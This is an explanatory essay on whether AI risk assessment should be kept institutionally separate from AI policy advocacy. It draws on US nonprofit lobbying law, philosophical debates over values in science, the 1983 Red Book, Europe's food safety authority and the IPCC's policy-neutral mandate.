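# Should AI Risk Assessment Be Institutionally Separated from AI Policy Advocacy?

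## What would it mean to separate AI risk assessment from advocacy?

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and how certain the estimate is. AI policy advocacy means trying to bring about a particular AI policy, such as a law that makes safety tests compulsory. Many people who assess AI risk also advocate for policies. Institutional separation would place the two jobs in different organisations, so that the people estimating the risk are not also campaigning for a policy. Governments have argued over similar arrangements for decades in fields such as chemical regulation and climate science. They are now being debated for AI because legislators are drafting AI laws, and much of the evidence on AI risk comes from organisations with views about what those laws should contain.

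Three kinds of organisation do most AI risk assessment. AI companies test their own models, outside evaluators test models or check the companies' safety claims, and official bodies then combine the evidence. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) described the official efforts as of August 2024: a UK-led international scientific report chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a network of national AI safety institutes, and a United Nations scientific panel still under negotiation.

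The campaigners are a mixed group too. In September 2026 a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, and others urged the Senate to let government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, which also does AI safety research. Companies and their backers have far more to spend. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated election groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. POGO, a government watchdog, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that the major companies' spending on lobbyists also jumped in the third quarter of that year. Supporters of stricter rules are spending money as well. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches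 $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one effort to win Republicans over to AI safeguards, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety money was entering election contests by October.

### One test result, from laboratory to legislature

A hypothetical example shows where assessment ends and advocacy begins. Suppose an evaluator gives a new AI model 20 tasks that each involve breaking into a practice computer network. The model succeeds at 12, while its predecessor succeeded at 3. This result measures a capability, but a hospital or a power company can learn very little from it alone.

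Risk assessment starts when the evaluator asks what would happen outside the laboratory, including how many real networks resemble the practice ones, how many would-be attackers could get hold of the model, and whether its safeguards would stop them. The evaluator might conclude that there is about a 5% chance that attackers will use the model to shut down a hospital network for several days in the coming year, and add that confidence is low because the figure depends heavily on a guess about the safeguards. The standard description of this work comes from work on toxic chemicals. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) divides it into four steps: establishing whether a chemical causes a given illness, working out how the probability of illness changes with the dose, estimating how much of the chemical people encounter, and describing the resulting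 risk and its uncertainty. The hacking example has rough counterparts to all four steps, although there is no dose-response curve for software.

Risk management is the decision about what to do, including which risks to accept. Under the National Research Council committee's definition, the decision-maker combines the risk assessment with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. For example, if a model carries a 5% chance of a hospital shutdown but also helps hospitals find their own weak points, the decision-maker still has to judge whether to hold it back.

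Policy advice comes between the estimate and the decision. For example, a Senate committee might ask the evaluator what could be done about a model. The evaluator could list options with the likely drawbacks of each: leave the matter to the company, give defenders access some months before everyone else, or require an outside test before release. It could also recommend the outside test. Either response counts as policy advice because a decision-maker asked for it. But making the recommendation also requires judging how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which can't be determined from the evaluator's test result.

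Advocacy begins when the evaluator tries to get its preferred option adopted, through opinion articles, coalition letters or briefings for journalists. If a senator introduces a bill to require outside tests and the evaluator's staff ask other senators to vote for it, they are lobbying, which is the part of advocacy that targets specific legislation.

US tax law lets research go surprisingly far toward advocacy before treating it as lobbying. Section 56.4911-2 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers charities that have opted for a fixed limit on their lobbying spending. Under it, a message to a legislator is lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. To count as lobbying, a message to the public must also encourage readers to act. The rule makes a broad exception for "nonpartisan analysis", which may argue for a position as long as it sets out the facts fully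 and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In one official example, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, endorses a pending Senate bill to ban it, and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study still qualifies for the exception, but it would not if its last line told readers to write to those senators.

Two further exclusions make the legal definition of lobbying even narrower than the ordinary meaning of advocacy. Technical advice to a legislative committee does not count as lobbying if the committee requested it in writing. Attempts to influence regulators do not count either, because the definition of legislation used by the IRS, the US tax agency, excludes actions by executive and administrative bodies. The hypothetical evaluator could endorse the bill on the final page of its report, send an agency a complete set of draft rules, and still truthfully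 say that it does not lobby.

### Four ways to keep the jobs apart

The strongest arrangement puts assessment and advocacy in different organisations. The evaluator has its own board, staff and budget, and takes no position on legislation. A campaign group that has never tested a model bases its arguments on the evaluator's published report. US tax law mostly recognises this division. If an unrelated group mails out the report with a call to action, the Code of Federal Regulations requires clear and convincing evidence, including evidence of cooperation or collusion, before the evaluator's research costs count as lobbying. The two organisations may still have informal ties, such as a shared donor or staff who move between them.

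A weaker form of separation uses linked legal entities. In the United States, this usually means pairing a charity with a lobbying arm, known as a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) after the sections of the tax code that exempt them.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct their gifts from taxable income? | Generally yes | Generally no |
| May it lobby? | Yes, within limits | Yes, without limit, if the lobbying serves its purpose |
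| May it support or oppose candidates? | No | Yes, if this is not its primary activity |

The IRS measures a charity's lobbying in one of two ways. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. The IRS sets no numerical limit and considers all the circumstances, including staff and volunteer time as well as money. Alternatively, the charity can choose the sliding scale described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance is 20% of spending for the smallest charities and a smaller percentage for larger ones. A charity that spends $10 million a year on its mission may spend $650,000 of that on lobbying ($225,000 plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million). The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million in spending. Any excess is taxed at 25%, and a charity that persistently overspends over four years can lose its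 tax exemption. A 501(c)(4), by contrast, may make lobbying its main activity, as the IRS confirms.

The two entities do not have to be very far apart, as Mayer (2024) explains in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics*. They may have identical boards, share employees and offices, and use similar names, but they must split shared costs reasonably, and the charity's money must not pay for anything the charity could not do itself. If they meet those conditions, the tax authorities do not attribute one entity's lobbying to the other. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce, a trade association under a different section of the tax code, had the same chief executive as its charitable foundation.

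This leniency has a constitutional basis. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in *Regan v. Taxation with Representation*. Justice Blackmun agreed only because a charity could easily set up an affiliate to lobby with non-deductible money, and later decisions endorsed his reasoning. On that view, the rule exists to keep tax-deductible gifts from paying for politics. Mayer describes a rival view that political activity is at odds with the nature of a charity, which would support attributing an affiliate's politics to the charity. Under current rules, however, the same director can sign both a charity's risk estimate and its affiliate's letter to senators.

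A mandate limit allows a single body to report findings but not to recommend policy. The best-known wording is the UN climate panel's promise to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Pouget and colleagues argue that international AI assessments should similarly address the issues policymakers face without prescribing policy, both to keep their scientific credibility and to stay out of global politics. On paper, a mandate limit separates assessment from advocacy less than linked entities do, because there is only one organisation. In practice, a strict limit may separate them more than two entities with the same director and staff would. Mandate limits usually don't specify what the body's members may say under their own names.

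The lightest form of separation is rules for individual experts, who may have to disclose their interests, refrain from public statements on pending decisions, or step aside from a discussion or vote (recusal). Such rules have to specify what counts as a problem. An expert who owns shares in the company behind the hacking model has a conflict of interest, a financial or similar stake that could sway judgment. An expert who testified in favour of the outside-test bill has a policy commitment, a publicly held position on what should be done. Some rules treat policy commitments as a form of bias or "intellectual conflict", while others ignore them.

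### Independent of whom?

Separation from advocacy is only one kind of independence. An evaluator that never endorses a bill might still rely on an AI company for fees or for access to the model, which puts its independence from industry in doubt. Official assessors face a similar problem. Pouget and colleagues warn that competition, legal concerns and conflicts of interest could bias the data companies choose to share with these assessors.

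A government institute may take nothing from companies and still answer to ministers who set its budget and tasks. The first international AI safety report was in a somewhat similar position, because the UK government set its procedures unilaterally, although it gave the chair full editorial control. Foundation funding raises a separate issue, since a foundation can pay for an assessment and a campaign at the same time, and the assessor will know which findings would please it.

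In political argument, "independent" tends to refer to only one of these relationships. The September 2026 letter to the Senate called for independent audits in a passage about how little AI companies can be trusted, so the signers evidently meant independent of the companies. An auditor that had campaigned for the letter's demands would still count as independent in that sense.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

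To judge whether separation is worth having, one needs some idea of what makes an assessment useful. The most widely used answer comes from David Cash, William Clark and their co-authors, who studied how scientific information reaches decision-makers in fields such as water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) they identified three qualities:

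- Credibility: the audience finds the information scientifically plausible and its sources trustworthy.
- Relevance, which they call salience: the information bears on a choice the audience actually faces, and arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: the audience regards the process as fair and as having considered the values and concerns of those affected.

All three depend on the audience's judgment, so the same report can be credible to security researchers and illegitimate to the company whose model it covers. Cash and colleagues also argue that an assessment needs a minimum level of each, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Their example of failure through irrelevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended readers, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists had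 asked.

Strengthening one quality can weaken another. Isolating scientists from politics can raise credibility, but it reduces relevance because decision-makers no longer help choose the questions. Involving decision-makers has the reverse effect. The team's follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they strengthen all three qualities together. The article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis communication. The framework deals with the boundary between experts and decision-makers, so it applies to campaigners only by extension.

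### The dispute

The case for separation is that few people can check an AI risk estimate. Legislators cannot rerun the tests, much of the data belongs to companies, and important research often appears outside peer review. Cash and colleagues observed that people in this position judge credibility by who took part, and discount results they believe "interests" determined. If an evaluator has lobbied for the outside-test bill, opponents can therefore dismiss every alarming result it publishes as biased, even when the result is correct. Their suspicion may also be justified. An organisation promoting a bill in Congress has reasons to choose the harsher test, publish just before the vote and withhold a reassuring finding, and those reasons can affect even honest staff. Separation removes both the temptation and the suspicion. On this view, the policy debate loses little, because campaigners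 can still use published findings in their arguments.

Opponents answer that separation addresses the wrong problem and creates new ones. Congress asked the National Research Council committee whether to separate risk assessment from regulatory decisions. After comparing agencies with different degrees of separation, the committee found no clear advantage in any of the structures. The main problem was a shortage of data, which reorganization would not fix, and a separate body would respond less well to what regulators needed to know. The committee preferred a clear conceptual distinction, backed by written assessments and independent scientific review. It was considering separation from regulators, who make decisions, rather than from campaigners, so its conclusion does not apply directly to advocacy. But the concern that separate assessors would be less useful to policymakers does apply,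 and it is stronger for AI because few people understand the most advanced systems. If those people must keep quiet about remedies, legislators will hear mainly from companies with a commercial stake and a great deal of money. Opponents also doubt that a neutral risk estimate exists to be protected. The committee itself acknowledged that assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with inferences, and that choosing between inferences can involve policy as well as science.

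## Can a risk be assessed without taking a side on policy?

Separating assessment from advocacy only makes sense if assessors can estimate a risk without relying on their own policy views. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether they can. The dispute is about the "value-free ideal", which holds that moral and political values may influence what scientists study and what society does with the results, but not how scientists judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

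### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953) made the classic argument against the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but the evidence never completely proves one, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This argument applies even to a scientist with no biases. Rudner set aside the points that scientists have biases and choose topics they care about. Defenders of the ideal could reply that good scientists try to suppress their biases, and that choosing a topic comes before the science starts.

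Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to hold back the AI model from the hacking example. Restricting it needlessly would cost C in delays and lost benefits, while releasing it and missing a real danger would cost L. If the probability of the danger is p, the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of releasing is p × L. Restricting is the cheaper choice when:

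p > C / (C + L)

Here is what happens when the evaluator estimates the probability at 5%:

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless restriction (C) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed danger (L) | 99 | 9 |
| Threshold for restricting | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of restricting | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of releasing | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Cheaper choice | Restrict | Release |

Both regulators accept the same estimate, and neither has misread the evidence. They disagree about whether a missed danger is 99 times or only 9 times as bad as a needless restriction. If the probability of danger is 5%, restriction is justified only when a missed danger is more than 19 times as bad.

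The formula assumes that a restriction works perfectly and that the regulator wants the lowest expected cost. A more cautious regulator might use the minimax rule, which means ignoring the probabilities and choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In this example, that regulator would restrict the model under both sets of costs. So the choice of decision rule is also a judgment that the 5% estimate can't settle.

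### Reporting only the probability

The obvious solution is for scientists to report the 5% and let someone else weigh the consequences of error. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, in reply to Rudner. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor inoculating children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. The vet and the doctor can each weigh the consequences of being wrong if the scientist reports the probability instead.

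Jeffrey was writing about the logic of science, but his reply is also the best philosophical argument for institutional separation. Assessors would supply p, politicians would choose C and L, and campaigners would be free to try to persuade the politicians.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and must already have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that his view had serious problems. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it looked nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

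Jeffrey's answer is more convincing for a scientist's private beliefs than for published advice. An evaluator can privately be unsure whether the probability is nearer 3% or 8%, but its report to a Senate committee has to contain some number or phrase. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

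### The choices behind a probability

Assessors also make many judgments before they have a probability to report. For example, laboratory animals usually receive much higher doses of a chemical than people do, so assessors must choose a mathematical model to estimate the effect of low doses. The National Research Council's 1983 report, often called the Red Book, describes a study that used three such models to estimate what dose of a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was 90 times the lowest, although all three came from the same experiment.

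The method of converting animal doses to human ones can also change the estimated risk, by a factor of up to 35. Counting benign tumours together with malignant ones often makes a chemical look more dangerous. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy", because the science often doesn't determine them and some options are more cautious than others. An assessor who wants to protect the public could take the most cautious option every time, and if four such choices each tripled the estimate, together they would multiply it by 81.

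The philosopher Heather Douglas, a prominent recent critic of the value-free ideal, finds such judgments even in the raw data. Her *Values in Science* describes an experiment in which rats received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Toxicologists evaluated slides of the rats' livers for signs of cancer three times over 12 years, and they disagreed about some of the slides. Repeating the study with a more precise method would have cost millions of dollars, so someone had to decide how to classify the ambiguous slides. Classifying a doubtful growth as malignant makes needless regulation more likely and a missed danger less likely.

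AI evaluators face the same problem with safeguards. Suppose the hacking model would have a 10% chance of causing a hospital shutdown if it had no safeguards. An evaluator that assumes the safeguards halve the risk would report 5%. One that believes a company's claim that they cut it by 90% would report 1%, and one that gives no credit for untested safeguards would report 10%. A regulator that restricts models above a 4% risk would release the model only in the 1% case. The evaluator's choice of assumption could therefore change the decision, even if the evaluator never mentioned policy.

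### Can careful wording solve the problem?

Douglas allows values only an indirect role when scientists interpret evidence. Values can help determine how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of error, but they can't serve as reasons for the conclusion itself, which would be a direct role. An evaluator may therefore demand less evidence before warning hospitals, because missing an attack would be terrible, but it shouldn't raise its estimate to help pass a bill.

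Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's reasoning directly, but Douglas suggests watching how it responds to new evidence. If the safeguards perform well in a thorough test, an honest evaluator should usually lower its estimate of the risk. One that refuses to do so either cares about only one kind of error or is treating its values as evidence, and in both cases outsiders have grounds to discount its claims. This check applies equally whether or not the evaluator campaigns.

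*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid the problem altogether. Betz wants elected institutions to set society's goals, rather than a handful of experts through their assumptions. He recommends that scientists weaken their claims until the evidence supports them beyond reasonable doubt. They can try several models, report ranges, and put doubtful assumptions into an "if" clause. If they know very little, they can say so. The evaluator would report that the risk is 1% if the safeguards cut it by nine-tenths, 5% if they halve it, and 10% if they do nothing, and that it can't tell which is right. Betz thinks a statement hedged this way can be as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic.

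Douglas had already responded to this idea in 2009, in a passage that Betz quotes. She argued that a statement about uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is still a moral judgment. Betz replied that sufficiently hedged statements carry only the sort of doubt that applies to every factual claim, and that policymakers can safely ignore that doubt. Douglas later restated her side in *Why inductive risk requires values in science* (2017).

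Betz's proposal works well for the safeguards, which involve one doubtful assumption and three results. It works less well for a long assessment. Ten assumptions with three plausible values each give 59,049 combinations, and someone has to choose which ones appear in the summary. A range of 1% to 10% is also little help to a regulator whose threshold is 4%. Betz acknowledges the concern that heavily qualified advice could lead to worse decisions or be ignored, and says it needs more study. He offers the UN climate panel's guidance on uncertainty as a model. One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

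Douglas's position is also difficult in practice because, according to *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk*, it requires scientists to frame social decisions and assess the full range of their consequences. The article argues that scientists should not have this job. A computer security specialist may have no idea how a six-month delay would harm hospitals.

But the two philosophers' advice overlaps for an evaluator writing a report. Betz points out that Douglas too favours making results conditional on stated value assumptions. Both would want readers to see what the evaluator assumed about the safeguards and how the result changes without that assumption. Moving the evaluator into a separate organisation would not make the assumption visible.

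### Why the Red Book advised against separate organisations

The Red Book committee reached a similar view by studying how chemicals were regulated in practice. Congress requested the study after disputes over saccharin, nitrites in food and formaldehyde insulation. Some reformers suspected that agencies adjusted their science to suit the regulations they wanted. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, proposed a central scientific panel to assess risks for all regulatory agencies, and a House bill would also have moved assessment out of the agencies.

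The committee took the suspicion seriously. Its closing chapter, *Recommendations*, from the National Academies Press, warned that an assessment could lose credibility if people merely believed that economic or political considerations had influenced it. That was why the committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management. However, it advised against moving assessment into a completely separate organisation, for several reasons:

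- Policy choices would move with the assessors. The new organisation would still have to choose between cautious and less cautious assumptions, and would then have to become politically accountable for them.
- Assessors and regulators need to talk. Assessors have to know the available options to calculate how much each would reduce people's exposure, and regulators have to understand how uncertain the results are.
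- Separation causes delays and mismatched priorities. The committee saw such problems when a research institute, NIOSH, assessed workplace hazards for a separate regulator, OSHA.
- Reorganisation is itself disruptive, and the benefits were uncertain.

Critics of separation also feared that agencies would lose their scientific expertise, but the committee found no sign of this.

The committee said that it had little relevant data for this advice and relied especially on its members' own knowledge and experience. Among the agencies it compared, OSHA had one directorate that both assessed risks and drew up the early options for managing them, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a separate office that assessed risks for several of its programmes. The committee did not find a clearly better structure, but this is weak evidence that separation makes no difference, because the agencies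 also differed in their laws, staff and histories.

The National Research Council committee wanted written guidelines for choosing between assumptions, rather than a new organisation. It distinguished an agency that is cautious about every chemical from one that becomes cautious only when it wants to regulate a particular chemical. Guidelines agreed in advance make such selective caution much harder. An AI evaluator could similarly announce, before testing any model, that it will give no credit for safeguards it hasn't tested. Readers might think the rule too harsh, but they would know that the evaluator hadn't invented it to stop a particular release.

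The committee recommended that employees of companies and members of environmental groups be allowed to serve on its independent scientific reviews, except in cases where they or their employers had a substantial interest or had publicly taken a position. Under this rule, an AI evaluator's staff could not review the evidence on a model if their employer had already called for restrictions on it.

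Better assessment would not end disagreement about policy. In the committee's example of formaldehyde, scientists from several agencies produced a joint assessment that the scientific community accepted, but the agencies did not regulate it in the same way. The committee saw nothing wrong with this, because agencies can have good reasons to respond differently to the same risk.

Officials sometimes separated risk assessment from policy more sharply than the Red Book had. The Red Book's committee explained why risk assessment could not rest on science alone. Soon afterward, in 1983, William Ruckelshaus, who led the EPA, said it must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", as quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991).

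Two later National Research Council reports called for assessors to work more closely with other people. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that the people affected by a risk help choose the questions from the start, and that discussion and analysis inform each other throughout. It criticized processes in which scientists explain their analysis to the public only after finishing it. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management but proposed a different order of work. It argued that agencies should first identify their options for reducing a risk and then design an assessment that compares them. It also called on the EPA to state its default assumptions clearly and set standards for departing from them. One reason for the change was delay. The EPA's assessment of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, had been under way since the 1980s.

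### Europe's separate food safety authority

The European Union chose the separation that the Red Book had advised against. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people through infected beef. A European Parliament inquiry then accused the European Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health. The Commission's scientific advisers on animal disease had worked under its agriculture department, which also managed that market.

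In 2002 a new food law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA assesses risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to do about them. The law allows them to consider other legitimate factors and to take precautions when the science is uncertain. The Commission can send EFSA specific questions, which keeps some of the contact that the Red Book committee valued. EFSA can also investigate other issues on its own initiative.

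The arrangement has had some success. In 2013 EFSA reported that three neonicotinoid insecticides posed a high risk to bees, and the Commission restricted them later that year despite opposition from manufacturers. A 2018 Commission review of the food law concluded that EU food measures had a stronger scientific basis than before, but that the public still found the process opaque. But the Commission was reviewing its own system, and Europe changed many other food safety rules after BSE, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from separation.

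Glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, was a harder test. In November 2015 EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people, eight months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic. Critics mainly complained that EFSA had relied on unpublished studies paid for by manufacturers. More than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban and for assessments based on published studies commissioned by public authorities. In 2019 the EU changed the law to make EFSA publish the studies that companies submit. EFSA's separation from the Commission did not protect it from this complaint, which was about its dependence on industry.

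EFSA's conclusion didn't settle the policy either. The Commission first proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for 15 years, but in 2017 governments could agree on only five. In 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern. Governments failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission approved another ten years. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the countries that refused to support renewal distrusted EFSA, accepted less risk, or worried about their voters.

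### Pielke's four roles for experts

Neither the Red Book nor the European food law says much about how an individual expert should behave when politicians want help. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. addressed this in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles. The hypothetical AI evaluator could play any of them:

- A pure scientist publishes findings without considering how anyone might use them. The evaluator would report that the model broke into the practice network in 12 of 20 tasks.
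- A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. Asked about hospitals, the evaluator would give its 5% estimate and explain the uncertainty.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular option, such as the bill to require outside tests.
- An honest broker sets out a range of options and explains the likely consequences of each, so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

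Pielke considers all four roles legitimate, but which one is useful depends on the problem. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so accurate information about its path nearly settles what to do. In a dispute over abortion, people disagree about values, so more facts won't produce agreement. Pielke thinks the first two roles suit problems like the tornado, and that experts in more divided or uncertain disputes have to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. AI policy often looks like the second kind of problem, since people who accept the same 5% estimate can still disagree about how harmful restriction or a missed danger would be.

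He mainly criticises "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim to report only the science while steering people towards a policy they favour. An evaluator would be doing this if it wrote that its tests prove the hacking model must not be released. The tests could at most support the 5% estimate, and the rest of the claim depends on the evaluator's unstated judgment of how bad each possible outcome would be. Open advocacy would at least let readers see that judgment and disagree with it.

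An honest broker can still point out that a proposed safeguard would fail, suggest a new option, or explain which choice fits which priorities. For example, it could say that holding the model back makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed attack would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay. But it must not recommend one option over the others or leave out options it dislikes. Under the definitions used here, an honest broker gives policy advice without a recommendation, so a mandate limit that bans only recommendations would allow its work.

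The role is difficult because no list of options is complete, so someone has to judge which ones to include. Pielke therefore thinks it suits a committee with varied views better than a lone expert. A small AI evaluator whose staff all favour the same bill would struggle to do it well.

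## How does the UN climate panel avoid prescribing policy, and has it succeeded?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to set out policy options without recommending any. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created it in 1988. The panel does no research of its own. Roughly every six years, more than a thousand volunteer scientists review the published research and write three reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to limit it. The panel's principles require the reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", although authors may discuss evidence that bears on particular policies. This is usually shortened to "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

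### How the panel writes a report

Governments take part in almost every stage. An outside review, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), described the process:

1. Experts and officials discuss what the report should cover, and governments agree on an outline. Governments also elect the panel's chair and a Bureau to oversee the work.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected leaders of each working group then choose among them.
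3. Outside experts comment on the accuracy, completeness and balance of the first draft.
4. The same experts comment on the second draft, and this time governments comment too. Review editors check that the authors take the comments seriously, but the lead authors have the final say over their chapters.
5. Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and approve it.

The last step takes several days and usually ends in an all-night meeting. The scientists determine what the summary covers, but they negotiate the final wording with the delegates. Governments only "accept" the much longer underlying report, which under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2011) means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed on every line.

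The IPCC puts assessors and decision-makers in the same room to approve its summary, whereas Europe's food safety law tries to keep them apart. Governments find it harder to dispute the summary later because their own delegates approved it, but they also get a chance to weaken findings they dislike. Some of the scientists and officials who answered the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire wanted changes to reduce political interference during approval.

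The panel has always considered it compatible with neutrality to discuss policy. Its 2007 report on limiting climate change compared carbon taxes with cap-and-trade schemes, which limit total emissions and let companies trade permits. It also estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases within a certain range would have an effect on global GDP by 2030 of between a 3% reduction and a slight increase. A government can use that estimate whether or not it thinks the cost is worth paying. But the report's summary also described government support, such as tax credits and technical standards, as important for developing new technology effectively. This was presented as a finding, but a minister who wanted tax credits could quote it almost as a recommendation.

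### Why the panel stopped debating policy

The panel began with a looser limit on prescribing policy. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, explain that it followed a small, underfunded advisory group from 1986 that was arguably too distant from policymakers to be effective. Parts of the US government also wanted governments to oversee such consequential science. During the panel's first cycle, from 1988 to 1990, one working group therefore debated how the world should respond to climate change, while the others assessed the science and the impacts.

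Several developing countries objected. Most participants came from richer countries, and the critics feared that the West would use its dominance of climate science to dictate climate policy. India was among those that wanted the panel to give up its policy role. In 1990 governments created a separate body, the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which drafted the UN climate treaty adopted in 1992. The panel went back to assessing evidence, and by its second report, in 1995, the working group that had debated policy was assessing the "economic and social dimensions" of climate change.

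People usually defend mandate limits as a way to protect scientists' credibility. Here the limit also protected governments that had few climate scientists of their own, so it was at least as much about legitimacy, in Cash and colleagues' sense. It did not remove all suspicion, and Pearce and Mahony describe widespread distrust in India of the panel as a possible tool of Western diplomacy. Developing countries and former communist economies made up 58% of the panel's member governments in the first assessment and 69% in the fourth, but the InterAcademy Council found that they still contributed relatively little to the work.

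### The "burning embers" diagram

The 1992 treaty commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but does not say how much warming would be dangerous. To help, one chapter of the panel's 2001 report included a diagram that became known as the "burning embers". Its coloured bars turn redder as the temperature rises, to show when different kinds of harm become more serious. The colours are blurred because the evidence was uncertain. The diagram was meant to provide a scientific judgment about impacts and leave governments to judge what counted as dangerous.

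Reviewers disagreed about whether the panel had avoided prescribing policy. A US government reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence to define danger came too close to prescribing policy. Others thought the diagram put the start of dangerous impacts at too high a temperature. Reviewers disagreed again when the panel prepared its 2007 report. One US reviewer considered the chapter far too prescriptive, even verging on the "theological". A German reviewer wanted the authors to engage much more closely with the idea of limiting warming to 2°C, which was becoming a political target.

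The reviewers may have wanted a report that suited their governments. In 2001, the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier agreement to cut emissions. But Americans and Germans have different traditions about where science ends and politics begins, so both reviewers could have been sincere. The panel has no internationally agreed definition of "prescriptive" to settle the matter.

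The 2014 report's authors drafted a version of the diagram that related the colours more closely to the 1.5°C and 2°C targets. When governments met to approve the summary, the UK, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the dotted lines so that the diagram would look scientifically neutral. The colours would still have reflected value judgments without the lines. Two people can agree about how many homes will flood at 2°C of warming and still disagree about whether the bar should be orange or red. Even listing the expected harms without colours would have required the authors to decide which harms to include.

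### Did the panel's scenarios steer policy?

Assessors can also influence a decision through the options they describe. The panel's 2014 reports included computer scenarios for keeping warming below the agreed limit. Many relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants that absorb carbon dioxide, burning them for energy, and burying the carbon dioxide released. Pearce and Mahony point out that this technology hardly existed and would have needed huge areas of land. They argue that the panel avoided the question of whether it was socially and politically feasible, and played down how much the scenarios depended on it.

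An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it exceeds the temperature target. A scenario in which it emits 1,300 billion tonnes and later removes 300 billion still meets the target. If the removal never happens, the world will have emitted 300 billion tonnes too much, and it will be too late to make the cuts that would have prevented this.

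Critics such as Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear: that their targets were still achievable even though they had done little to cut emissions. Mahony and Silke Beck worried instead that the scenarios could become self-fulfilling. After 2015 the technology appeared increasingly often in national plans, although it was unproven and the public had never agreed to it. The panel had made it look like a normal policy option without recommending it.

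The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Governments also adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and its ambitious temperature goals would have made carbon removal more attractive whatever the panel had written. Leaving carbon removal out would have had consequences too, because the targets would have looked much harder to reach. The panel would have been more neutral if it had shown the scenarios with and without carbon removal side by side and put the difference in the summary.

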